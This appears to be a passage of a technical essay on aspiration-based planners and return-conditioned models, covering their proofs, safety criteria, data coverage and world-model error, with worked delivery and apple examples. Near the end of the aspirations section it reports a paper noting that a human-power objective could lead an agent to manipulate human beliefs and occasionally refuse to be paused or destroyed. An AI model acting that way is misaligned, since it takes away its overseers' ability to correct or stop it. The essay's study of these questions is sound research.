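The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. In a terminal state, the aspiration and the remaining return are both zero. Now suppose that the planner meets its aspiration on average from every state that could come next. Let λ be the relative position of the aspiration in the action's interval. Step 5 gives the next state the aspiration (1 − λ)Vmin(s′) + λVmax(s′), so the expected return after taking the action is

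Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + (1 − λ)Vmin(s′) + λVmax(s′)] = (1 − λ)Qmin(s, a) + λQmax(s, a).

The right-hand side is the action's aspiration, by the definition of λ. The probabilities in step 3 make the average over the two candidates equal the state's aspiration. The claim therefore holds one step earlier, and repeating the argument proves it for every earlier step back to the start.

The planner can pick candidate policies by any criterion, as long as they lie on the correct sides of the current aspiration, and a suitable pair always exists. Picking them by a coin toss, by variance or by a badly designed safety measure gives the same expected return. The planner can check in advance whether the target is feasible and refuse the task if it isn't, but it can't as easily check whether its model is correct.

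The method also works when the target is an interval. Each action's aspiration is then an interval no wider than the current one, and the planner balances the midpoints. The method guarantees that the expected return falls inside the target interval, but not where in it.

### Several measures at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. SatisfIA gives the example of a climate-managing system that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. Dima and colleagues extend the algorithm to such goals. With d quantities, the return becomes a list of d numbers, and the target becomes a region of acceptable averages. This region must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable averages is also acceptable.

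The set of reachable averages is also convex, but it can have a complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues work with a simpler shape inside it. Its corners are the averages of d + 1 reference policies that they choose, which makes it a line segment for one measure, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Any reachable target point lies inside such a shape for some choice of reference policies.

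In each state, the planner makes one free choice from all its actions, using any criterion the designers like. It also picks d + 1 other candidates, one for each corner, that can move the average back in that corner's direction. It then gives the free choice as much probability as it can while keeping the average acceptable. With a single measure, the planner ends up with the free choice and one of the other candidates as a counterweight. In the apple example, if the free choice is walking, the counterweight can be staying at home, with probability 1/6.

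The region of acceptable averages can shrink as the episode proceeds. A smaller region leaves the planner more freedom in its current choice and less in later ones. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up this freedom evenly over the remaining steps.

Preparing an episode takes computation proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each step then takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. For targets of the simplest shape, this time grows at most with the fourth power of d. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many trials it takes to find suitable reference policies, but they ran 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8 in random environments with ten steps. The average number of trials was below 2d + 1 for every d.

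These computing requirements are low for an exact method, but a situation described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. In tasks of that size, the planner would have to learn approximate intervals, and the theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

With several measures, designers can also move a known harm out of the secondary criteria and into the target. They can define a measure that is 1 if a certain accident happens and 0 otherwise, and require an average of at most one in a million. The guarantee then covers the accident as well as the task. In the delivery example, they could ask for an average of 10 parcels and an average damage of at most 1. But the limit applies only to the average, so a planner that took the careful route in 999 runs and the shortcut in one would satisfy it exactly.

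### Measures for choosing between candidates

A low variance makes the return more predictable, which is usually what a user wants from a target. The variance after an action is the expected square of the remaining return minus the square of its expectation. Dima and colleagues compute the expected square M by another backward calculation,

M(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r² + 2rV(s′) + M(s′)],

where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state and M(s′) the expected square. Here r is treated as fixed for each transition. Both V and M depend on what the planner will do later, so it has to work out its own future choice probabilities first.

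SatisfIA's researchers also tried a cheaper substitute, the squared deviation of aspiration:

SDA(s, a) = [e(s, a) − e(s)]² / [Vmax(s) − Vmin(s)]².

Here e(s) is the current aspiration and e(s, a) is the aspiration of the action. SDA is meant to capture the variance added by large differences between the two, but it leaves out variance from the environment. In the shopping example, public transport has an SDA of zero, walking about 0.007 and staying at home about 0.17. Minimizing SDA therefore selects public transport, which gives a variance of 4.25 instead of 1.25.

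Two other simple measures are meant to discourage extreme actions. The squared extremity of aspiration, SEA, is 4(x − 1/2)², where x is the relative position of the action's aspiration in its feasibility interval. It is 0 in the middle and 1 at either end. The squared extremity of Delta, SED, has the same form, but it uses the position of the action's expected immediate reward between the smallest and largest that any action offers. (Delta is the researchers' name for the reward in one step.)

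Disordering potential looks further ahead. Dima and colleagues want to keep the agent out of states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through an internal fault or on purpose. They measure unpredictability by Shannon entropy, which is log n for n equally likely outcomes. The potential H is zero in terminal states, and elsewhere

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)],

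H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a), with the sum over all actions.

The potential is the greatest entropy the agent could produce, counting its own random choices as well as chance events. In the apple example, staying at home has a potential of log 1, or zero. Walking leads to a choice between two purchases, so its potential is log 2. Public transport has a potential of log 3, because an agent that tossed a fair coin at the market would fail to arrive, buy one pack or buy two packs with probability 1/3 each. A planner that avoids disorder would favour staying and walking, which also have lower variance, over public transport.

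Disordering potential counts possibilities without regard to their value, so a state in which everything is in ruins and nothing more can happen scores zero. The researchers therefore list other measures, such as the expected distance between the final and initial states. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a side effect, but it requires someone to define the distance.

### Fourteen apples in a week

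A second apple example tested the two extremity measures, and both did badly. An agent has seven days to come home with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six apples. Harvesting two apples a day would reach the target without any extreme action.

A planner that minimizes SEA harvests six apples on the first day. All thirteen actions keep the target of fourteen within reach, and the interval for harvesting *a* apples runs from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, with its midpoint at *a*. The largest action, six, has the midpoint nearest to fourteen. On the second day the aspiration is eight, and six is again nearest. The agent harvests the last two apples on the third day and then does nothing for the rest of the week.

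Minimizing SED has the opposite effect. The least extreme immediate reward is zero, so the agent waits four days, the longest it can wait and still harvest fourteen apples. It then has to harvest two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two.

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEA | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
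| SED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

When the two measures are added together, the resulting plan depends on how they are scaled. The researchers add the squared distances without the scaling in the two definitions, and the agent harvests mostly early, picking six, four, two and one apples in the first four days. With the scaling, it harvests mostly late, picking none on the first day, one on each of the next three, two on the fifth, and four and five in either order on the last two.

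SatisfIA's researchers think both measures fail because they are calculated one step at a time. This seems right, since a criterion that added up the squared harvests over the whole week would select two apples a day, the even division that has the smallest sum of squares. Both measures had seemed plausible ways to prevent extreme actions, and it took a worked example to show that they cause them. In a larger task, nobody could work through all the steps by hand to find such a problem.

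### Why the researchers keep the choice random

Dima and colleagues advise against simply taking the action with the best score. They propose softmin choice, in which the probability of action a is proportional to

exp[−β × L(a)].

L(a) is the loss, a weighted sum of the criteria, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the planner ignores the criteria and chooses each action with equal probability. As β grows, it comes closer to always choosing an action with the lowest loss. Designers can also fix the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions and let the planner adjust β to match.

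The main argument for softmin is that the list of criteria may be incomplete. If it is, a planner that strictly minimizes the loss is optimizing a misspecified objective, which aspirations were supposed to avoid. The fourteen-apples example supports this argument, since strictly minimizing a reasonable-looking measure produced the most extreme harvests available. Strictly minimizing one criterion can also leave too few actions to choose from using the other criteria, especially towards the end of an episode, when perhaps only one action still hits the target exactly.

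Dima and colleagues add that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. How safe this is depends on how common harmful actions are. Choosing uniformly at random is a good precaution if one adequate action in a million does serious damage, but a bad one if one in four does.

The planner can also combine criteria by filtering. It keeps the actions whose loss on the first criterion lies in the lowest tenth of the range, applies the second criterion to those that remain, and uses softmin only for the last criterion. Unlike a weighted sum, a filter does not let a very good score on one criterion make up for a very bad score on another.

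### The delivery routes again

To average 10 parcels, the planner can choose the usual route A, the careful route B, the gamble C or the shortcut D.

If the planner minimizes damage first and variance second, it selects B, the careful route. The gamble also does 0 damage, but its variance of 100 is higher. Strict minimization picks the best policy every time in this example, while a return-conditioned model would pick it about once in twenty.

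If variance is the only criterion, A, B and D tie with a variance of zero. Choosing among them with equal probability gives an average damage of (1 + 0 + 1,000)/3, or about 334, compared with 2.2 from conditioning. Adding disordering potential as a criterion would not help, at least if each route counts as a single action, because the shortcut leads to its result with certainty. Only a criterion that reflects the damage separates the shortcut from the careful route.

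Now suppose the planner uses softmin with damage as the only criterion, scaled so that the shortcut has a loss of 1. The usual route then has a loss of 0.001, and the other two have none.

| Inverse temperature | Chance of the shortcut | Average damage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 250 |
| 1 | 11% | 110 |
| 5.6 | 0.12% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0015% | 0.35 |

The planner needs an inverse temperature of about 5.6 to make the shortcut as rare as conditioning does, and the method gives the designers no reason to choose that value. If they chose a lower one to keep plenty of randomness, the planner would do much worse than imitating the drivers. Filtering avoids the problem in this case. It first keeps A, B and C, which are in the lowest tenth of the damage range, and then keeps A and B, which are in the lowest tenth of the variance range among those three, so the shortcut is never chosen.

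Softmin also depends on how the designers list the actions. Suppose that the shortcut runs through a park with 100 parallel paths, and the world model treats each as a separate action with the same damage. At an inverse temperature of 5.6, the total chance of driving through the park rises from 0.12% to about 11%. A return-conditioned model is immune to this particular change, because dividing the one recorded shortcut among 100 labels does not make it more frequent. (Dima and colleagues also mention divergence from a default policy as a possible criterion, which would bring such frequencies back in.)

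Repeated draws raise a similar problem. If a van passes 20 junctions that offer the shortcut, and the planner has a 1 in 800 chance of choosing the shortcut at each, the chance that the van takes it at least once is about 2.5%. Designers would have to account for the whole run when setting the temperature.

### The case for a fixed decision rule

In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, SatisfIA's researchers explain why they doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize. People disagree about morality and may have no common standard to discover. Even if they had one, it would be very hard to turn it into a formula that a computer can evaluate, and to check that a powerful agent follows that formula.

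They propose separating the world model, which may be learned and improved, from the decision algorithm, which should be hard-coded so that designers know its principles in advance and can verify its properties. This excludes designs in which a single large neural network turns observations into actions, such as a return-conditioned transformer. An engineer who wants to know why the transformer took the shortcut has to study the records and the network's internal calculations. With the planner, the engineer can look up the predicted damage, the weight on damage and the temperature, and change any of them.

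This is a real advantage, and a fixed rule makes results like the theorem possible. The engineer can inspect the rule, but its inputs may come from a learned world model that is as hard to understand as any other network. The planner also calculates the maximizing and minimizing policies before it starts, to find the feasibility intervals. It does not normally follow these policies, but the basic design contains them, and a fault in the part that sets the aspiration could cause the planner to follow them.

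The researchers also acknowledge that an agent could meet its aspiration by getting another agent to maximize something. A complete rule against maximizing would have to forbid this too, but they left it outside the project's scope.

The case for the criteria is weaker than the case for the algorithm. SatisfIA rests on the hypothesis that some useful safety criteria have little to do with particular human values, such as how much the agent changes its environment or how novel its behaviour is. The researchers compare these criteria roughly to advice such as caution, modesty and patience. If the hypothesis is true, designers could avoid much of the difficulty of specifying values. But in spring 2024 the researchers described the project as exploratory, without clear conclusions. The simulations that Dima and colleagues report in detail measured how much computation was needed, not how often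 an agent does harm. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an earlier version that learned from experience, which did well at choosing among slot machines but fell short in more complex settings.

### From aspirations to human power

The last post on aspirations that Heitzig lists is from July 2024, and the *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) followed in August. His work since then has moved towards a single, much more ambitious criterion. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a planner to preserve and increase the power of the people around it.

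They define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The planner does not try to discover what a person actually wants. For every goal g that the person might have, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)², with the sum over possible goals.

The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham regard 2 as a natural choice. With an exponent of 2, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has a power of 1. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has a power of log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0, so the formula favors reliable options over a larger number of uncertain ones. When the planner combines different people's power, it gives more weight to those who have little.

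This design keeps much of the earlier approach. The planner still uses a world model and an explicit formula, avoids learning individual values, and chooses partly at random. But it no longer has a target return. The 2024 hypotheses ruled out maximizing any function of the state of the world, while the new planner softly maximizes such a function. Designers could also use human power as a secondary criterion for a planner with a target. This would keep the theorem and replace several simple measures with one that has a clearer purpose.

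Heitzig and Potham argue that the objective gives an agent reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes a learning experiment in a small simulated grid and calls for tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people. It also lists less welcome behaviour that could emerge, including manipulating human beliefs and occasionally refusing to be paused or destroyed. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it.

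## What representative data has to mean

A return-conditioned model can only be as safe as its training data, which people often express by saying that the data must be representative. "Representative" here covers four requirements. The data must include episodes that reach the target return from the states the agent will encounter. Those episodes must contain harmful and harmless behaviour in acceptable proportions. Their returns must come from choices rather than luck. Training must also produce a model whose behaviour follows the target it is given.

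### Coverage of the target

The formula for reweighting behaviour divides by P(r | s), the share of recorded episodes through state s that ended with the target return. If this share is zero, the formula is undefined. A network still outputs an action, but that action need not resemble what people did, and the bound on harm no longer applies.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove how close a model comes to its target when the share is small but not zero. Their model has learned perfectly from unlimited data, and they make three assumptions:

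1. From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes ended with exactly the target return.
2. Every action has one usual result, and the probability of any other result is at most ε.
3. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the target, as the Decision Transformer does.

If an episode has H steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

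The factor H² appears because a surprise can happen at any of the H steps and can reduce the reward by at most H. As in the cost bound, the term 1/α appears because the episodes that reach a rare target can be mainly ones in which something unusual happened.

In a ten-step task where one action in a thousand has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 3.25 × 100, or about 0.3, if 80% of the records reached the target. If only one record in a thousand reached it, the limit is about 100, which is useless because the return can't exceed 10. If no action has an unusual result, the shortfall is zero however rare the target is, as long as some records reached it.

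The theorem as stated bounds only how far the return can fall short of the target, which is the main concern for someone who wants high returns. When the number of steps is fixed, it also implies a bound on overshoot, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an overshoot into a shortfall and the assumptions still hold.

The limit cannot be much tighter in general. Suppose the only available action gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Then a fraction ε of the records has a return of 1, and a model with a target of 1 gets an average return of ε. The shortfall is 1 − ε, and the theorem's limit is 1 + 2ε.

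With finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues require stronger coverage. The remaining target has to be common enough in every state, not only at the start, and the model must not visit any state much more often than the recorded agents did. The error bound then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times as many episodes.

Plenty of data about every action is not enough for a return-conditioned model, because it learns from the total returns of whole episodes. In one of their examples, where nothing depends on chance, the better of two routes gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes an action that the recorded agents chose one time in ten. Every action is common in the records, but in a task of H steps, a return above H/2 occurs at most once in 10^(H/2) episodes. For 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. A planner needs to see the result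 of each action only a few times, because it can calculate the return of a sequence that no agent ever carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, warns that a return-conditioned model is limited both by what its dataset covers and by how far parts of different episodes can be combined.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation. They recorded random walks of a point on a plane, where each step in a central goal earned 1 and each step in a surrounding ring earned −1. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more steps in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well.

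These examples concern high targets, but a modest target can lack coverage too. If everyone in the records tried as hard as they could, the data may contain few episodes that show how to stop at a moderate return safely.

### Proportions among the episodes that reach it

A target can have excellent coverage and still lead to disaster. Suppose drivers in the delivery example took the shortcut on 400 runs instead of one and the usual route on 361 instead of 760, with everything else unchanged.

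| Policy | Recorded runs | Share after conditioning on 10 parcels | Contribution to average damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: usual route | 361 | 45.1% | 0.45 |
| B: careful route | 39 | 4.9% | 0 |
| C: gamble | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| D: shortcut | 400 | 50% | 500 |
| E: idling | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Expected damage rises from 2.2 to about 500 per run, although the model still delivers 10 parcels every time. Statistics about the return don't reflect this increase, because 80% of records still have 10 parcels and the minimum KL divergence from the data is still 0.22. The cost bound still holds, but it is now 400.36/0.8, or about 500, because the drivers did 400 units of damage per run.

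If its world model is correct, a planner that minimizes damage first and variance second still takes the careful route on every run. The extra shortcuts might even help by giving it more evidence about the damage. The same 400 records are therefore useful for learning an action's effects, even though they are harmful for learning whether to take it.

Reckless drivers could cause such a skew, but so could an engineer who copied the rare routes until each appeared often, to make the data more varied. A much smaller skew also matters. If the 1,000 runs included eight shortcuts in place of usual routes, conditioning would give an average damage of about 10.9, five times the original figure. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen records would miss all eight about two times in three.

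Training also has to preserve the proportions of behaviours in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, a Decision Transformer can learn to output the single value that minimises mean squared error. That value is the average of the recorded ones. If half of the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average is to drive straight into it, a dangerous action that isn't in the data. A model that predicts a probability for each action avoids this.

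### Returns earned by choice

Suppose the user of the original records asks for 20 parcels. Only the gamble delivered 20, on about 50 of its 100 runs, so the model gambles every time. It delivers 20 parcels on half of its runs and none on the others, for an average of 10.

As in the earlier gambling task, the selected records contain only the wins. The model can copy the drivers' decision to gamble, but it cannot choose the outcome. Russo writes that a policy that imitates successful actions "cannot re-create the luck".

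Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a model reliably reaches a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal doesn't help predict its states once its actions are known. A return of 20 doesn't meet this condition, because an episode reaches it only when the gamble succeeds.

The problem can be severe when a target return is both high and rare. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 10 and another yields 100 with probability 1%. A model with a target of 100 takes the risky action and receives 1 on average.

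Luck can also invalidate the cost bound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drivers have clear roads and each deliver 10 parcels without damage, while the other 100 meet a traffic jam. Of those 100, 99 accept the delay and deliver 8 parcels each, and one takes the shortcut, delivers 10 and does 1,000 units of damage. Average damage is 1 per run across all 1,000 runs, and only about 1.1 across the 901 that reached the target.

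A model with a target of 10 does far worse, averaging 100 damage per run, about 90 times what the bound seemed to allow. It still meets a jam on one run in ten, because copying drivers who had clear roads doesn't prevent jams. Every recorded driver who met a jam and still delivered 10 parcels took the shortcut, so the model takes it in every jam. The target was common at the start of the run, but its coverage in the jam was only 1%. The target therefore has to be common in the states the agent reaches, including the unlucky ones.

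Very high targets also favour volatile actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that conditioning on a high return selects actions with a good upper tail, not a good average. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. One arm usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs mostly near 0 or 1. The data policy pulls every arm equally often, and success means a payoff above some threshold.

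The sizes are easy to estimate if all 99 volatile arms have the shape in the middle of Russo's range:

| Threshold | Steady arm exceeds it | A volatile arm exceeds it | Chance of the steady arm after conditioning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.24% |

The steady arm's original chance of being chosen was 1%. A threshold of 0.8 triples that chance, but a threshold of 0.99 cuts it to about a quarter of its original value. Payoffs above 0.99 then become more common, which is consistent with Russo's theorem that conditioning never makes success less likely. But the designer wanted a high average payoff, and the average falls below that of choosing at random.

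Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, trains the model on the average returns of groups of episodes. One network sorts the episodes into these groups, and another predicts the next state from the earlier states, the actions and the group. Training pushes the sorting network to form groups that don't help with this prediction. The tests covered the gambling task, Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that 1 is the best possible average. Ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, and ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81.

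That is good evidence that the diagnosis is right. But Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not handle random rewards and that it can merge two very different behaviours whose average returns are equal. Their method replaces the return with a learned description of the episode, and training removes any information about random rewards and transitions from that description. Merging matters here even if the averages are correct, because the usual route and the shortcut both average 10 parcels. Removing luck from the labels therefore leaves the proportions of the two routes in the training data as important as before.

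### A model that obeys its target

Even suitable data do not guarantee that a trained network will do as the user asks. Wachi and colleagues separate the error into parts. For a model trained on n episodes of H steps each,

average return ≈ target + (H²/√n) × F(target) + bias.

F is a random function with mean zero that depends on which episodes are in the data. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this part of the error, and doubling their length quadruples it. Its sign can differ between targets, so a model may exceed one target and fall short of another. More episodes do not remove the bias. The bias is small if outcomes are nearly certain and the network can represent the right policy, but part of it is inversely proportional to how common the target is in the data.

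The theorem describes what happens as n becomes large, and it assumes nearly certain outcomes and well-behaved training. It doesn't give the error of a particular model. Wachi and colleagues measured that error in constrained Decision Transformers, which take targets for both reward and a safety cost. Some models exceeded the cost target, others stayed far below it, and others did both at different targets.

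With the target cost set to a limit of 20, the model for a simulated four-legged robot moving in a circle incurred 2.23 times the limit, and the model for a drone in a similar task incurred 1.12 times the limit. The models stayed within the limit on the other seven tasks, but on one of them the cost was only 1% of the target. The designers had recorded the harm that this cost measures and set an acceptable amount, so the failures do not come from a forgotten criterion.

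*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the network's design. A transformer weights each input item by an attention score, and the scores for one step add up to one. In a Decision Transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged robot, nearly all of the attention went to states and actions, leaving little for the target return. The model kept collecting reward at almost the same rate after passing the target.

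Their fix keeps the returns separate from the states and actions. One component applies attention only to the sequence of remaining targets, so it can't ignore them. Another uses the current remaining target to rescale the network's representation of the current state or action. They tested seven evenly spaced targets per dataset, between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, and measured errors on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The average error fell from 19.5 to 10.8 over twelve datasets of simulated robots, and from 67 to 21 over four Atari games. For a running robot with records from agents of medium skill, the error barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3.

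*Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a critic, a network that estimates the return to expect after an action. Its method, Doctor, generates a candidate action for each of several targets close to the requested one, then takes the action whose estimated return is closest to the request. On three robot tasks, this check reduced the average error from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4 and from 28.6 to 12.0. Low targets remained difficult. In a maze where the agent earns more by staying close to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

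Q-ALIGN DT uses a critic during training instead. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, raise or lower the target slightly and apply a penalty if the critic's estimate for the model's action moves in the opposite direction. The penalty enforces only the order of the critic's estimates, so they need not be exact. Yang and Zhang tested targets at intervals of 100 over the whole range of the benchmark. Q-ALIGN DT's average error over nine datasets was 9.0 points, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 18.6 for the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer's advantage over the Decision Transformer was smaller than in its designers' tests, perhaps because those tests left out the extremes of the recorded returns.

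### Whether a critic changes what the model inherits

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer has no critic and still learns only to predict recorded actions. With enough data, its best possible predictions are the same as before, so the records still determine the choice between two ways of reaching the same return. A critic would also influence that choice.

A simplified version of Doctor could draw 300 candidate routes from the conditioned delivery model, the most that Pei and colleagues tried per decision, and keep the one whose estimated return is closest to 10. If the critic is exact, the usual route, the careful route and the shortcut all tie at 10, so breaking ties at random leaves their proportions unchanged.

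Real critics make small errors, so suppose the critic estimates 10.0 parcels for the shortcut and 9.9 for the other two routes. The shortcut makes up 0.125% of the draws, but it appears at least once among 300 candidates about 31% of the time, and the method chooses it whenever it appears. Average damage rises from 2.2 to more than 310. An error of a tenth of a parcel would hardly affect how well the model meets its target, yet it can outweigh almost all the evidence in the records about which route is normal. Using fewer candidates limits the increase in damage, since choosing among N independent draws can make an action at most N times as likely.

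Doctor's critic learns to estimate the return of the best continuation found in the data, which can cause a different problem. If the user asks for five parcels, the method gives the best score to actions after which even the best continuation delivers only five. Loading only five parcels and wrecking the van halfway both meet this condition. Driving normally and going home early scores worse, because a full delivery is still possible until the van turns back. The transformer would have to propose the harmful action before the critic could select it, so clean records still give some protection.

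In Q-ALIGN DT, the effect depends on the target. The penalty doesn't change actions that are already correctly ordered, so at ordinary targets the model is guided mostly by imitation. Yang and Zhang prove that at extremely high targets the model's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated return, provided that the data cover all actions. They present this as an advantage over erratic behaviour at unfamiliar targets. It also means that an action's frequency in the data stops mattering, so the cost bound no longer applies. Some earlier methods push the model towards high estimates at every target. One of them, QT, had an average error of 34.2, worse than the Decision Transformer without a critic.

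An experiment by Pei and colleagues is more encouraging. They trained Doctor on simulated medical records from a policy that avoids high-risk treatments, then set the target to 40% or 80% of the highest recorded return. Compared with plain imitation, adverse events fell by 52% at the lower target and 40% at the higher one, and returns rose at both. So a critic does not have to make inherited behaviour worse, at least when the records come from a cautious policy. To find out whether it does in general, researchers would have to compare how often the model and the people in its data use each way of reaching the same return. The usual measure of error does not measure this, because a delivery model that took the shortcut on every run would have an error of zero.

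## What an accurate world model has to mean

Heitzig's theorem guarantees the target return only if the world model gives every outcome its correct probability, which no learned model does. A small error per step usually changes the average return only slightly, but it can make estimates of the secondary criteria badly wrong. A planner that ranks actions by those estimates tends to pick the actions whose harm the model underestimates.

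### What a small error costs

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps. The model predicts the reward for each action correctly but is slightly wrong about which state comes next. We measure this error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to the same event, and assume it is at most ε after every action.

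Now run the planner's policy in the real environment and in the model side by side, with the same random numbers wherever possible. While both runs are in the same state, they take the same action, and the chance that they then move to different states is at most ε. The chance that they have separated after t steps is therefore at most tε. From then on their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected returns differ by at most

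ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2,

or roughly εH²/2. For 100 steps and an error of 0.001 per step, this is 4.95 out of a possible 100.

Textbooks such as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) call results of this kind the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve the limit by noting that two runs that have separated cannot separate again. The chance that they are still together after t steps is at least (1 − ε) to the power t, which gives

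H − [1 − (1 − ε)^H] / ε.

| Steps | Error per step | Simple limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 499.5 | 367.7 |

A two-state example shows that the limit can't be lower. The agent earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one, which it can never leave. If it always stays in the good state, it earns 100 in 100 steps. If it slips into the bad state with probability 0.001 per step, it earns 95.21 on average, which is 4.79 less.

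Lobel and Parr show that an agent that maximizes return in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit, because the model can underrate that policy and overrate the one the agent picks. The doubling doesn't apply to an aspiration-based planner, whose expected return in the model equals the target exactly. If the target is an interval, the planner can succeed despite the error. For example, if any average from 45 to 55 is acceptable, a planner that aims at 50 over 100 steps still succeeds with an error of 0.001 per step.

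ε has to cover every situation the planner enters. In the proof of the lemma in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the total error is a sum of one-step errors along the policy's path in the real environment. A model can be very accurate along recorded routes but much less accurate along the route a planner chooses. The paper concludes that better results must come from what models learn to predict well, because a cleverer proof can't improve the bound much.

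The choice of candidate actions also determines how much an error in the model matters. In the market example, suppose that public transport arrives half of the time, but the probability in the model is two thirds. With a target of 2.5 apples, two policies meet the target exactly according to the model. One takes public transport and buys an average of 3.75 apples when it arrives, and the other walks with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home. The first policy actually averages 1/2 × 3.75 = 1.875 apples, while the second still averages 2.5 because it doesn't depend on the incorrect probability.

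### Good predictions of the return, bad predictions of harm

The two-state example also shows that a model error can affect a secondary criterion much more than the return. Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.001 per step, but the model predicts that it never slips. The model then overestimates the average return by about 5%, but it predicts zero variance when the true variance is about 298 (a standard deviation of about 17). About 9% of episodes return less than predicted, some by nearly the whole return. A planner that uses the predicted variance to avoid unpredictable policies would give this policy a perfect score.

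Damage can be much larger than the return. If the model overlooks a 0.1% chance of 1,000 units of damage, it underestimates the expected damage by 1 unit, which is as much as the usual delivery route does in a whole run. If the van delivers its parcels either way, comparing predicted with actual returns will never reveal the mistake.

Some current models leave out such information by design. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works and sorts learned models into overlapping families. The game-playing program MuZero belongs to a family that predicts only what is useful for its task, such as rewards and the value of positions. Dreamer compresses observations into a compact internal state and learns from imagined episodes, so it may lose information about a hazard. Genie generates interactive video that can look realistic but get physical causes wrong.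 OccWorld predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied, a more explicit representation that can still miss rare objects. Wang and colleagues note that a feature irrelevant to reward may still be relevant to safety.

They also cite evidence that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step need not correlate with how well an agent performs when planning with it. Designers therefore have to test the predictions that the criteria use, for the actions the planner is choosing between, rather than rely on a single accuracy score for the model.

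### The optimizer's curse

A planner that chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss favours actions whose true loss is low, but also actions whose loss the model underestimates. The model's errors are therefore more worrying than they would be if the planner's choices were unrelated to them.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even if every estimate is right on average. In one of their examples, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2. Likewise, when the estimates are of costs, the lowest one tends to be too low. In a correction to the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment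 shrinks as the true values move further apart, so it is worst when options are nearly equal. A planner with a long list of acceptable actions may face many such options.

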